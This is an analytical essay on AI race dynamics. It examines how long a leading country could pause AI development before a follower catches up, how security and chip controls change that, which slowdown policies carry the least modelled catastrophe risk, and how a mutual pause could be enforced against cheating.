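When a leader halts, a follower that had been keeping pace six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if diffusion supplied about 80% of its progress before the halt, and exactly six months if diffusion supplied none.

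Gan inferred the 80% rather than measuring it. He calculated the share that would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both judgements by the AI Futures Project. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. In the full version of his model, where research speeds up as AI improves and chips accumulate, the share is 81%.

He then changes one thing about the follower at a time. The last row comes from a different part of the paper, where the follower makes up for the lost diffusion by doing more research itself.

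| Change to the follower | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved, and nothing replaces it | 14.9 |
| Diffusion halved, and its own research rises enough to keep its old speed | 7.6 |

Good security and secrecy might roughly halve diffusion, which would let the leader pause for about three months longer. But if the follower fully replaces what it lost, the leader can pause for about four months less than if it hadn't closed the leaks, because the follower no longer slows down when the leader does. So a leader that intends to pause benefits from closing leaks only if followers can't adapt completely.

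Full replacement looks infeasible because the follower would need about ten times as many chips for research. The last row requires the follower's own research to run about three times as fast, and in Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Partial replacement is more likely and would leave the catch-up time somewhere between the two rows.

Gan's follower is also weaker than IFP's. Its own research equals what 1.7%, or about a sixtieth, of the leader's computing power would produce, while IFP puts the top Chinese laboratories' computing power at about a sixteenth of the Americans'. With a sixteenth, the follower's own research would run at a quarter of the leader's pace, and the follower catches up in 9.1 months in the nearest case in Gan's paper. If the rest of the model is right, nine months is therefore a better guess than 12 for how long a leader six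 months ahead could stand still.

Security also delays catch-up longer if the leader adopts it well before it needs to pause, because lower diffusion lets the gap widen while the leader is still moving. Gan's table doesn't show this effect because it cuts diffusion only at the moment of the pause. In the constant-speed version, halving diffusion on the day of the halt lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, and halving it a year earlier lengthens it to about 21. The full model gives smaller gains, with 14.9 months instead of 16, but early adoption still helps more.

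Gan also finds that when the follower keeps racing, some ways of slowing down are much worse than others, judged by the chance of a global catastrophe. His model gives an 80% chance for a full-speed race, but that result follows from his assumption that the leader's development alone carries a 75% chance, so it is not an estimate of the real risk.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
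|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Limits each month's risk to a ceiling | 97% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% |
| Devotes 5% of computing to capability research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |

The ceiling and the rule about older models delay the leader at a late stage, when capabilities are highest, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous point. Gan's model therefore ranks a cap on computing power above a limit on using AI in research, the two examples ChinaTalk gives of limits on inputs. The ranking depends on his assumption that the danger ends when the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If the follower's own development stays dangerous after that, the chance is 86% or higher for every policy in the table.

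In that version of the model, secrecy could also raise the chance of catastrophe if it covered safety research. After the leader's longest pause, that chance is 94% if the follower learns about safety only by itself, at half the leader's rate, and 47% if it also adopts half of what the leader learns. A leader that keeps its training methods secret still has good reason to publish its safety findings, although some of those findings are also training methods.

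### A pause that both sides agree to

A leader doesn't use up its lead if the follower pauses too. Gan asks how long an agreement to pause could last when each side can cheat. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

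If the follower cheats, the leader has to detect it and restart before the follower catches up. The shorter the catch-up time, the more inspection the agreement needs, and at some point inspection costs more than the agreement is worth to the two governments. In Gan's main example, this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause. If restarting takes two months, the limit comes in month 11. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

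If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, the main example extends to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

A follower that was six months behind but had as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. Chip controls therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, but that advantage would shrink if China replaced American chips and copied outputs with its own.

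Gan chose the values that governments put on safety and control, and says that some of them aren't based on evidence. The dates are also sensitive to the assumed risks. When he replaces the mild risks in the main example with those of his catastrophe scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6 and 10. Before month 6, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond wouldn't deter anyone.

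### How much lead is enough

All of this assumes that somebody will eventually decide the lead is long enough to use, which Qian doubts. People in Washington wanted tighter chip controls and less distillation so that the United States could feel more comfortable slowing down, but they couldn't tell her how far ahead is far enough.

She thinks evidence about the lead won't settle the matter, because the demand for a longer lead comes from anxiety about losing to China. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to its electricity, data or engineers. She finds that these matter little within the period of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for missing chips. If she is right, an extra three months from better security would change nothing, and "get ahead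 first" would become "a permanent cudgel" against any attempt to regulate the speed of AI.

Her objection is strong against people who want a longer lead for its own sake, but it has less force against a plan that specifies beforehand what the time is for. Gan's 6.9 months, for example, is the time a government needs to catch a cheater at a price it will pay. IFP proposes a similar plan without a date. It would define which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and, if companies cross that line, encourage them to move people and chips to safety work or to new uses for existing models.

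The main argument for preserving as many months as possible is that AI may soon do most of the work of improving AI. In Gan's scenario, going from a model that automates programming to one that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months, and half of that progress comes in the last three. When the leader finishes, a follower six months behind has made about 30% of the progress, and a follower one month behind has made 75%. A month near the end is therefore worth more than six months at the beginning, and a theft of weights in the final weeks would erase nearly all of the lead.

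Nobody knows whether progress will look like that. IFP says that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while METR, which measures what AI systems can do, predicts in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of the research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. IFP also thinks full automation might only keep the present trend going, in which case a month of lead would be worth about what it is now.

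Being overtaken need not decide the outcome, even when progress is fast. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats and passes it. The leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because a follower that has pulled ahead has nobody to learn from and has far fewer chips. A temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could do something irreversible with it, such as disabling the other side's data centres. Governments that fear this will want a longer lead when AI improves faster, and will be less willing to use up any of it.
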